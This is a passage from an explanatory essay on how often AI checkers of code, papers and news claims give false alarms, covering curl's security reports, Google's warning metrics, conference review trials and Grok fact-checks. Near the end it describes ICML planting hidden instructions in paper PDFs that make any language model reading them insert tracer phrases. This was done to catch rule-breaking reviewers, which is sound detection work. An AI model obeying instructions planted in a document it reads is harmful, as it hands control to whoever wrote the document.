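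The maintainers have a stake in the verdicts because every confirmed vulnerability means extra work for them, and Stenberg says he aims to reject more reports. A different judge might have accepted more than five of the 45. Outsiders can check the verdicts on reports of low and medium severity, all of which curl has handled in public since 26 October. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg promises to reconsider any verdict if someone makes a convincing case against it.

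He argues for a higher standard partly because of the workload, but also because publicly announcing some flaws protects nobody. Many recent reports describe strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. In others, the fault appears every time, so a developer would notice it immediately.

An argument over whether to classify a curl bug as a vulnerability lasted months, though nobody disputed that the code was wrong. curl checked a website's certificate incorrectly when the site's name began with a dot. Such names are illegal in the internet's address system, so an attacker would generally need to be on the victim's machine or network already. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE contacted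 curl about the case in February, May and June, and Stenberg gave much the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE agreed with him.

The label matters because security teams around the world have to check whether they use the version affected by a CVE and then update it. For example, a vulnerability scanner at a large US power infrastructure company flagged a copy of curl's code library in a Windows system folder, and the company's IT staff asked the curl project to upgrade it. Stenberg replied that he couldn't, because an unknown application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Such work is worthwhile if the flaw is dangerous, but wasted if it is one of the 36 ordinary bugs that were mislabeled.

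### What a report costs the people who receive it

In 2025, each report to curl took three or four members of its seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only 5% of reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours on reports for each one it found. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

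By the following spring the share of genuine reports had tripled, but the number of reports had grown even faster. In the first half of 2025 curl received about two a week, of which about 1.9 were not vulnerabilities. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day. If 15% of seven weekly reports are genuine, the other six are not, so the maintainers were dealing with about three times as many invalid reports as before. The false discovery rate does not measure the volume of reports, which is what wears people out.

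Good reports also take more work to handle than bad ones. When a flaw is real, someone has to judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and write a public advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all of his days on this work. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. Halfway through the release cycle, the project already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project.

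The maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July, except from paying customers. Within days they felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation. Stenberg thinks the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. It did not reduce the number of unreported flaws, and large numbers of reports were arriving again by the autumn. The move to public handling in October was a second attempt to cope, in the hope that outsiders would share the work.

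AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines, even for simple flaws, and often explain the same thing several times. Stenberg asks senders to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, partly because anyone who can't do so has not understood the flaw. He also asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. AI tools are good at writing these, and a working one can show in minutes that the flaw exists, but a person still has to judge whether it matters.

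Authors who use RoastMyPost read the flags they ask for. At curl, the sender spends a few minutes and some money on computing, while the recipients spend hours. Senders have little reason to hold back a doubtful flag, especially if a confirmed vulnerability would earn them credit. Even the 45 reports that curl had asked for were a strain, so Stenberg entered them into the project's tracker over several days to soften the impact on his team. When he wrote about them, eleven of the bugs still needed attention, and nobody had yet looked at another 23 that the scanner had listed as ordinary bugs.

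### Why curl still wants AI to check its code

Stenberg still considers AI checkers significantly better than any earlier kind of code analyser at finding security flaws, and he warns that a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find. People often advise him to ignore "AI slop". He replies that the word no longer fits, because the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because a machine found it would leave users exposed.

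One of his reasons is that an AI checker can detect when a comment describes one behaviour while the code does something else. It can also examine code for platforms on which the maintainers can't run their other tools, and find wrong assumptions about the rules of the protocols that curl implements or the quirks of other people's libraries. AI tools are usually good at explaining what they find, if long-winded, while older analysers were bad at it.

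The results support him. In April he expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November it had confirmed 81, the same number that the bounty had rewarded between 2019 and July 2025. Nearly all the vulnerabilities he has graded in recent years have been of low or medium severity, but the one Tong found in September was serious.

Stenberg gives the most praise to the collaboration with Aisle, a security company whose engineers have run AI tools on curl for about a year. Their work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and they have contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg credits the accuracy of their findings partly to the skilled people behind the tools. This suggests that having an expert filter the flags before the maintainers see them helps, but it isn't proof, because he doesn't say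 how many of Aisle's reports the team rejected.

Expert involvement doesn't guarantee a high yield of confirmed vulnerabilities either. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues of varying severity. About a week later the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of 12 June.

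About 91% of the scanner's flags had been right about the code, but after the November batch he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Google had the same experience years earlier with conventional code checkers, which look for fixed patterns and don't use a language model. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) therefore uses a different measure, the "effective false positive", which is any warning after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not wrong warnings that prompt developers to make the code clearer.

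People react to correct but trivial warnings just as they do to false ones, according to a Google book on software engineering published on the website of Abseil, a Google code library.

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from a checker called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. The effective false-positive rate, meaning the share of warnings that led to no action, was 56% if filing a report counts as action and 84% if only a fix does. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

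Sometimes people report a correct warning as wrong because its wording is unclear. One Google checker warned programmers who passed too many values to a certain text-formatting function. About once a week someone complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right each time. The function accepted only one type of placeholder, and the programmers were using others. The complaints stopped when the team added that fact to the message, though the checker's accuracy hadn't changed.

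Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop a program from being built. For warnings that appear while colleagues review a change to the code, the limit is 10%. An engineer originally chose that number somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to keep developers satisfied, and other companies use a similar cutoff. Developers can mark a warning "Not useful", and if these clicks become too common relative to requests for a fix, the team turns the checker off until its author improves it. The clicks probably understate the true rate of effective false positives, because a developer who ignores a warning may not click anything.

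By this measure, the November batch at curl falls between the two earlier figures. Four of the 45 flags needed no fix, and another eleven were bugs the maintainers had not yet dealt with. The effective false-positive rate is 9%, just inside Google's limit, if they eventually deal with all eleven, and 33% if they deal with none.

A limit on false alarms designed for Google's warnings doesn't transfer easily to security reports. A Google developer sees the warning while working on that code and can often apply a suggested fix with one click. Checking a report to curl takes hours, and the code it concerns may have worked for years. But a missed vulnerability in curl could affect billions of devices, which justifies accepting more false alarms. How many more depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

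Timing also affects how people receive a warning. In Google's surveys, developers thought 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program were real, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already in use. Testing and review had presumably removed most of the serious errors from the older code, which is another example of the base-rate effect. curl also uses AI tools to review proposed changes before they are added to the program, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without them. He has far fewer complaints about these reviews than about the reports on finished code.

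### An AI reviewer for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had a similar argument about Sashiko, a language-model tool that comments on proposed changes. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, wanted to make it a mandatory part of the process for the code that manages memory. In support, he pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another developer, objected that this was a rate per review and that the rate per comment must be worse, as bexelbie (2026) recounts in *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?*

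Stoakes's objection is sound, and the difference could be large. Suppose a review counts as a hit when at least one of its comments is right, and each comment has the same independent chance of being right. A 60% hit rate would then mean that 26% of comments are right if each review has three comments, or 17% if each has five. Correct comments may cluster in the same reviews, which would raise the share, so the 60% can't be converted into a precision without counting the comments.

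Stoakes nonetheless considered the tool promising. According to the Linux news site LWN, his main objection was to Morton's demand that developers respond to every point Sashiko raises. The tool can produce new comments endlessly, and the maintainers who would have to deal with them were already overworked. He and another developer, Pedro Falcato, wanted the tool to stay advisory for now.

Other maintainers were less polite. In May, Kozlowski (2026) complained in *Stop false review statements* about the number of false positives and misleading comments. Sashiko had prompted the complaint by issuing a formal reviewer's statement, in which a developer vouches for having checked a change. He argued that a tool can't make such a statement.

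Morton's rule would require developers to write an answer even to false alarms they recognise at a glance. It would also make the tool harder to evaluate, because the project couldn't see which comments developers would otherwise ignore. Google's developers were free to ignore warnings, which let Google tell which ones were useless.

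## Trials of AI feedback at scientific conferences

Computer science conferences, which review full papers and are the field's main place of publication, have tried several ways of using AI feedback. Before STOC and ICML in 2026, an AI tool sent authors private comments on their papers. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers received private comments on their own reviews. AAAI in 2026 showed an AI review of every paper to its authors, its reviewers and the chairs who decided whether to accept it. A wrong comment does more damage when more people see it and when they know the paper less well, so an error rate that is acceptable in one of these trials can be too high in another.

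Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which measure what willing respondents thought of the feedback, and from randomised trials, which measure whether it changed what people did. Neither measures whether individual comments were correct. None of the figures in this section is a precision or a false discovery rate.

### Private feedback for authors

Authors could send a draft to PAT, Google's checker, and get a report before the submission deadlines of two conferences. The trial at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, was in November 2025, and the one at ICML was in January 2026. They covered over 4,700 submissions, about 4,500 of them at ICML. Both trials used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one PAT used when it later found 26 of 29 known errors in the SPOT benchmark test.

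Taking part was voluntary. Woodruff told authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the reports were "for your eyes only" and that the programme committee would not receive them. ICML also kept its reports out of the review process. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors after both trials.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
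| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a substantive gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | not reported | 31% |

The figures for grounded feedback are shares of authors, not of comments, so they don't show how many comments were wrong. An author who thought 40% of the comments were right and one who thought 5% were right would presumably both fall outside "mostly grounded". The survey also shows that people can value feedback they don't fully trust. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful without considering it mostly grounded.

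The ICML helpfulness figure of 90.7% is doubtful. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that only 73.3% of authors rated the feedback very or mostly helpful, although both accounts give 92.1% as the share who would use PAT again. The retrospective has 869 answers, 136 more than the other account, but these can't explain the difference, because the share would fall only to 76.5% even if all of them were negative. The two accounts probably counted different answers as helpful.

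Published figures for the share of STOC participants who found the feedback helpful also vary. ICML gave 94% when it announced its own trial. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) gives 97%, but that figure covers only authors who agreed to have their feedback published, and they were probably more satisfied than average.

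A bigger problem is that most users never answered the survey. ICML received about one answer for every six papers in the lower count. If every author who didn't answer was disappointed, only about 15% of the papers had a satisfied author. That is very unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

The answers about gaps in theory are more informative than the ratings, because a gap counted only if it took more than an hour to fix, and authors rarely spend that long repairing something they believe is correct. The 11.6% at STOC is only about 14 people, but they are specialists in mathematical proof, and Jayaram and colleagues point out that STOC's reviewers rarely check proofs in full. The 35.4% at ICML covers only authors whose papers contained theory. Jayaram and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this figure is higher because ICML papers may be less rigorous. The question may also have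 covered milder problems at ICML, since one author there listed "missing theoretical justifications" among the critical issues PAT found.

### Why authors can put up with wrong comments

The errors that PAT found could be very serious. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months. Fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content. As with RoastMyPost, mistaken comments do an author little harm in comparison, but the harm depends heavily on who reads them.

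Suppose a report contains twelve comments, six of them wrong, and an author needs five minutes to dismiss each wrong one, or half an hour in total. If 11.6% of reports reveal a substantive gap, as the STOC survey suggests, authors spend a little over four hours on wrong comments for each gap they find. If the same reports went to people who had never seen the papers and needed an hour for each wrong comment, the time would rise to about 52 hours per gap.

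STOC's *Experimental Program* warned in its terms for the trial that the model might wrongly flag steps that rely on "folklore", meaning results that specialists know but nobody has properly written up. A specialist will immediately recognise such a flag as wrong, and may add an explanation for other readers. According to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, authors filtered out the mistakes and used the rest of the feedback as a starting point for their own checks.

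The failures that authors reported most often were outdated knowledge, misread PDFs and false claims that a proof was wrong. The first two, also seen with RoastMyPost and in ChatGPT's checks of Wikipedia, are easy for authors to dismiss, and Google has since improved PAT's search and PDF conversion to address them. False claims about proofs take longer to rule out, and Google is still working on that problem.

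Authors, like RoastMyPost's users, may have dismissed correct objections to their own work, so the true share of grounded comments could be higher than the survey's figure. It could also be lower if authors accepted confidently worded objections without checking them.

Jayaram and colleagues note that if authors use private feedback to remove the obvious flaws from a weak paper, reviewers may have to work harder to see that it is weak.

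### Unrequested feedback on preprints

The PAT trials had no comparison group, so it is unclear what authors would have fixed without help. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a randomized experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They used a language model to generate feedback on 31,020 papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. For a random half of the papers, they emailed the authors a private link to the feedback. They did not contact the other papers' authors.

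Over the next month, authors in the first group posted 0.005 more revised versions per paper, an increase of 12.55%. The feedback led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or nine instead of eight.

PAT may have had more effect. Its users had asked for feedback and were about to submit, while the arXiv authors had posted their papers one to five months earlier, and many probably never opened the link. The models of 2024 were also much weaker.

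Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, while the effect on other papers was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar for authors early in their careers. Both groups may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments.

Some of the extra revisions may have happened only because the email reminded authors of their paper. Wang, Liang and colleagues argue against this because authors who received the feedback seemed to make somewhat more changes of substance, but they call that analysis exploratory. Revisions made in response to wrong comments are also not improvements.

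### Private comments to reviewers at ICLR

At ICLR 2025, a model commented on the reviews instead of the papers. The system, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews.

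The system posted its comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments. Reviewers knew that a language model had written them and were free to ignore them.

Two calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 each drafted a list of comments on a review, and a third merged the lists. A fourth removed mistaken, unclear or nitpicking comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The feedback then had to pass four automated tests, which required it to be constructive, address the reviewer, do more than restate the review and follow the format. If it failed, the system started again. After a second failure the system posted nothing, which happened for 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews were good enough to need no feedback.

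None of the four tests checked whether a comment was true. The main protection against false comments was a strict rule that the model could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage of the paper, so it rarely did. Most comments asked the reviewer to be more specific, and such requests are seldom false, though they can be useless. The trial therefore shows little about how reviewers would handle a model that often disputes their facts.

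Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Some reviewers would have made changes without feedback, so it didn't cause all of the revisions. The difference of 17 percentage points may also slightly overstate the effect, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but were already good. But even if nobody revised the selected reviews that got no feedback, the revision rate for the whole selected group would still be 22.4%, which is 13 points above the control group, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

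One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table that appeared to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The authors no longer had to answer a question their paper already covered, but the new question called for new results.

Thakkar and colleagues tested whether revised reviews were better by showing two AI researchers the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, describe this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. The result is good evidence that taking the advice helped, at least in the two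 researchers' judgment, but most reviewers who received feedback did not revise at all.

The feedback had small effects on the discussion that followed. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Reviewers were lukewarm about the AI feedback. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers and interviewed nine. The average rating for usefulness was 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, not significantly different from neutral. Interviewees called the comments generic, and several ignored them. One said that the tool made only very general suggestions, such as adding more references. Another had asked the authors for an additional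 experiment and explained why, but the tool suggested that he ask them why they had not done it.

Some interviewees found the comments useful for softening their tone or giving authors clearer instructions. One added two or three sentences to a review of about 200 words, though he didn't think the tool was very useful. Most changes that survey respondents described added detail or made the wording clearer. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, and one interviewee resented getting criticism after he had finished the work.

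In this sample, 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. People who answer a survey about a tool are probably more engaged than those who don't, so the true average opinion may be even less favorable. The PAT survey results may be skewed in the same way, and no trial shows how far those respondents differed from everyone else.

### A public AI review at AAAI

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, went much further for its 2026 conference, giving all 22,977 papers that entered full review one review written by GPT-5 and labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation. Authors, reviewers and chairs could read it, and the chairs could consider it when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase.

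Authors could reply to the reviews only if their paper reached that second phase. If a false criticism contributed to an earlier rejection, the authors, who were best placed to refute it, could not respond in time. At STOC, the same criticism would have taken up a few minutes of the authors' time.

The system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) examined each paper in five stages, including one for the correctness of equations and proofs and one for significance. It could run programs and search the web. After drafting a review, it checked the draft against the paper and removed unsupported claims. The process cost less than $1 per paper.

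A second model then looked for problems such as offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The second model did not have access to the papers, so it could not check whether the reviews' criticisms were correct.

In a separate test with 783 planted errors, the system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage that checked significance found 53% of the errors of that type, but filtering reduced this to 45% in the finished reviews. Biswas and colleagues did not measure false alarms in this test.

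The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about one human or AI review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. The table shows the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Aspect of the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 points better |
| Raising points not previously considered | 0.61 points better |
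| Thoroughness | 0.48 points better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 points worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 points worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 points worse |

AI reviews were better at identifying technical errors and also contained more of their own. Both can be true because a reviewer who makes many technical claims has more chances to find an error and to make one. A human reviewer who writes two paragraphs about novelty won't find technical errors in the paper or introduce any in the review.

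The comparison has a weakness, because mostly different groups rated the two kinds of review. Reviewers and chairs supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. Authors may judge human reviews harshly, especially after a rejection, which could make the AI reviews look better in the combined figures. When Biswas and colleagues analysed the groups separately, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. Reviewers and chairs are probably the better guide, though they have their own reasons to defend human reviewing.

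The AAAI survey received only 2,009 responses about AI reviews, so at most 9% of those reviews were rated. Among the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, caution that a review can be helpful without being a reliable evaluation. The written comments at AAAI support this, since the most common criticism was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

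Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Yet 46.6% thought it raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Many of those concerns were presumably too minor to affect the overall judgment, or supported an opinion the reviewer already held.

If the 13.8% rate held for the whole committee, and each paper had two reviewers who decided independently, about a quarter of the papers would have had at least one reviewer whose evaluation changed. The survey doesn't show whether the criticisms that changed evaluations were correct. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group for testing whether the reviews affected decisions.

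### Reviewers' own use of models at ICML

Reviewers also use language models on their own initiative. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 on two policies for this use. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

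Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers switched a random 1,686 to the conservative one. They also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had said either was fine, and compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers under different policies. This comparison covered 940 papers.

| Outcome | Conservative papers | Permissive papers | Same-paper difference (permissive minus conservative) |
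|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating by area chairs (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Only review length differed in both comparisons, and the effect was small. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the comparison between papers and less than a tenth in the same-paper comparison.

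Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive papers slightly higher, but half of that difference disappeared after controlling for length. The same-paper comparison showed no difference in quality. Kim, Deng and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A similar bias toward longer reviews could have inflated the 89% preference for revised reviews at ICLR, which were also longer.

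The experiment does not rule out that using a language model affects a reviewer's scores, because it tested the policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive one. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 48% of reviews by the randomised reviewers as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one, a gap of only 13 percentage points.

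The size of this gap affects what the experiment can rule out. The 95% confidence interval for the same-paper difference in scores runs from about −0.07 to +0.07. If the policy changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as the survey implies, using a model moved their scores by at most about 0.1 points on average. If it changed the behaviour of only 13%, an effect of half a point is still compatible with the data. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since Pangram can't detect a reviewer who uses a model only to understand the paper. However, people may hide forbidden use even in an anonymous survey.

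An unchanged average score doesn't show that the models were accurate, because a false criticism that lowers one paper's score and a missed flaw that raises another's can cancel out. The area chairs' quality ratings don't show it either, because AI-written reviews may look better without being more accurate, as Kim, Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 41% said they had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor banned. Most of the reviewers who used models said they checked the output very carefully, but nobody verified this.

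ICML took far more care over accuracy when it looked for reviewers who had broken the ban. It hid instructions in the PDFs for any language model reading them to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from about 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked it for innocent explanations. The organisers estimated the chance of any false alarm among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

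The method identified 398 violators among reviewers who had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. The method flagged about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the conservative policy, so it probably missed most violations. When a flag leads to punishment, it is sensible to miss more violations in order to make fewer false accusations.

Researchers are divided on official AI reviews, and their answers depend on what they are asked. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers in one survey did not support such reviews. At ICML 2026, 53.9% of respondents favoured some kind of trial alongside human reviews, including 22.2% who wanted AI reviews for every submission, as at AAAI, and 31.7% who preferred a service that authors could opt into.

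NeurIPS planned an experiment for its 2026 conference that more cleanly separates the use of a language model from the policy on using one. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, use a model freely or use one with structured guidance. The model is built into the reviewing site, so the organisers should have a much better idea of who used it, although reviewers could still use another model elsewhere.

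To measure accuracy, a conference could also draw 300 AI comments at random and ask experts outside the review process to judge them. A sample of that size would give the precision to within about five percentage points. Judging them would take 50 hours at ten minutes per comment, roughly the pace of the scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues. That is little work for a conference the size of AAAI, which had a committee of over 28,000 people. The experts should judge human comments in the same way, because human reviewers are less reliable than one might expect. In an earlier experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues describe, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

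## AI fact-checks shown to the public

On the social network X, anyone can reply to a stranger's post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, answers in public, even though the poster didn't ask for a check. Authors who got a mistaken comment from PAT could often dismiss it in minutes because they know their own papers. Many people who see Grok's answer know less about the subject than the poster does, and few will look anything up while scrolling through a feed.

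False alarms are tolerable in private feedback, but they do more harm when shown to the public. A wrong verdict can persuade readers that a true statement is false and make its author look careless or dishonest. The damage depends on how often the verdicts are wrong and whether readers believe the wrong ones.

### Experiments on belief

In an influential early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, some also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 (now a very old model), and some could click to reveal those verdicts.

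ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and expressing doubt about 13. Its false-positive rate per claim was therefore 20%, although with so few headlines the real rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Four of its 22 "false" verdicts were wrong. Half the headlines in the experiment were false, and the share of wrong verdicts would be higher if false headlines were less common.

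DeVerna and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well people told true headlines from false ones when they saw ChatGPT's verdicts. People who had to see the verdicts were 13 percentage points less likely than people who saw none to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and 9 points more likely to believe false headlines that it was unsure about. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones. ChatGPT could hardly have done the same, because it confirmed only three of the true headlines.

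*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes a similar test using GPT-5.1 with web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one and then rated it again. Some chatbots used left-leaning news outlets and others right-leaning ones, but people believed both about equally. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

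| Headline | Chatbot said "true" | Chatbot said "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.96 / −1.02 |
| False | +0.45 / +0.27 | −0.78 / −0.85 |

When an AI fact-check wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true changed trust less than half as much. People could sometimes spot false headlines on their own, which probably partly protected them from that mistake.

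The chatbots still helped on balance. Even if one got only 80% of the true headlines right and called the other 20% false, average trust in true headlines would rise by more than half a point. So the 2024 finding that people believe wrong verdicts still holds, but the finding that a model's verdicts don't help people overall was probably due to ChatGPT 3.5's poor accuracy.

However, the newer experiments may be too favourable to the chatbots. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and He and colleagues told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so a chatbot could often look up the published answer. Accuracy is probably lower for claims that nobody has checked yet. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between.

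Readers don't seem to discount a fact-check just because AI helped to produce it. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found that fact-checks still persuaded readers who knew AI was involved. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that chatbot verdicts changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But responses to Grok split along party lines when people knew the verdict was Grok's, while responses to Perplexity, a rival chatbot, did not.

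Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political headlines with varying numbers of likes and shares. Likes and shares had no measurable effect on how accurate people thought a headline was, but people who saw ChatGPT's accuracy labels gave ratings that closely followed them. This may be partly because the headlines ChatGPT called accurate looked more believable anyway.

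Checking the evidence would protect readers from wrong verdicts, and people value evidence when it is provided. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people AI verdicts along with two documents that they could open with a click. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But they had been asked to judge the verdicts and had up to five minutes for each one. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

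### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

For 100 of the posts, the researchers also obtained verdicts from professional fact-checkers, who agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Perplexity agreed with them 57.7% of the time and Grok 54.5%. A later version of the study used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Grok-3 agreed with these fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (59.3%). A sample of 188 has a margin of error of about seven points, so Grok-3 may still have been somewhat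 worse than a human fact-checker, or somewhat better.

These scores may not apply to the bot the public uses. In the 100-post sample, versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API (the interface for programmers) agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also tested chatbots through their APIs and couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online.

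Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one bot was seriously wrong in each of these cases, so the average rate of serious errors across the two is at least 6.8%.

Overall agreement combines the error of calling a true post false, which harms its author as well as its readers, with the error of calling a false post true, which mainly harms readers. A check that Wack and Warren ran on Grok's answers from early 2026 helps separate the two. They asked a Perplexity model to judge 600 of the posts again. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

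If Perplexity was right every time, about 20% of Grok's "false" verdicts were false alarms. Grok gave "true" and "false" verdicts about equally often, so it would have called 18% to 21% of true posts false and 15% to 17% of false posts true, depending on whether one counts posts or requests. These figures are rough because Perplexity was wrong in some of the disagreements, and both bots can make the same mistake after reading the same web pages.

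Another comparison uses Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that Grok and Perplexity labeled as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. This comparison covers only missed errors, because Community Notes does not display notes that confirm a post.

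| Checker | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
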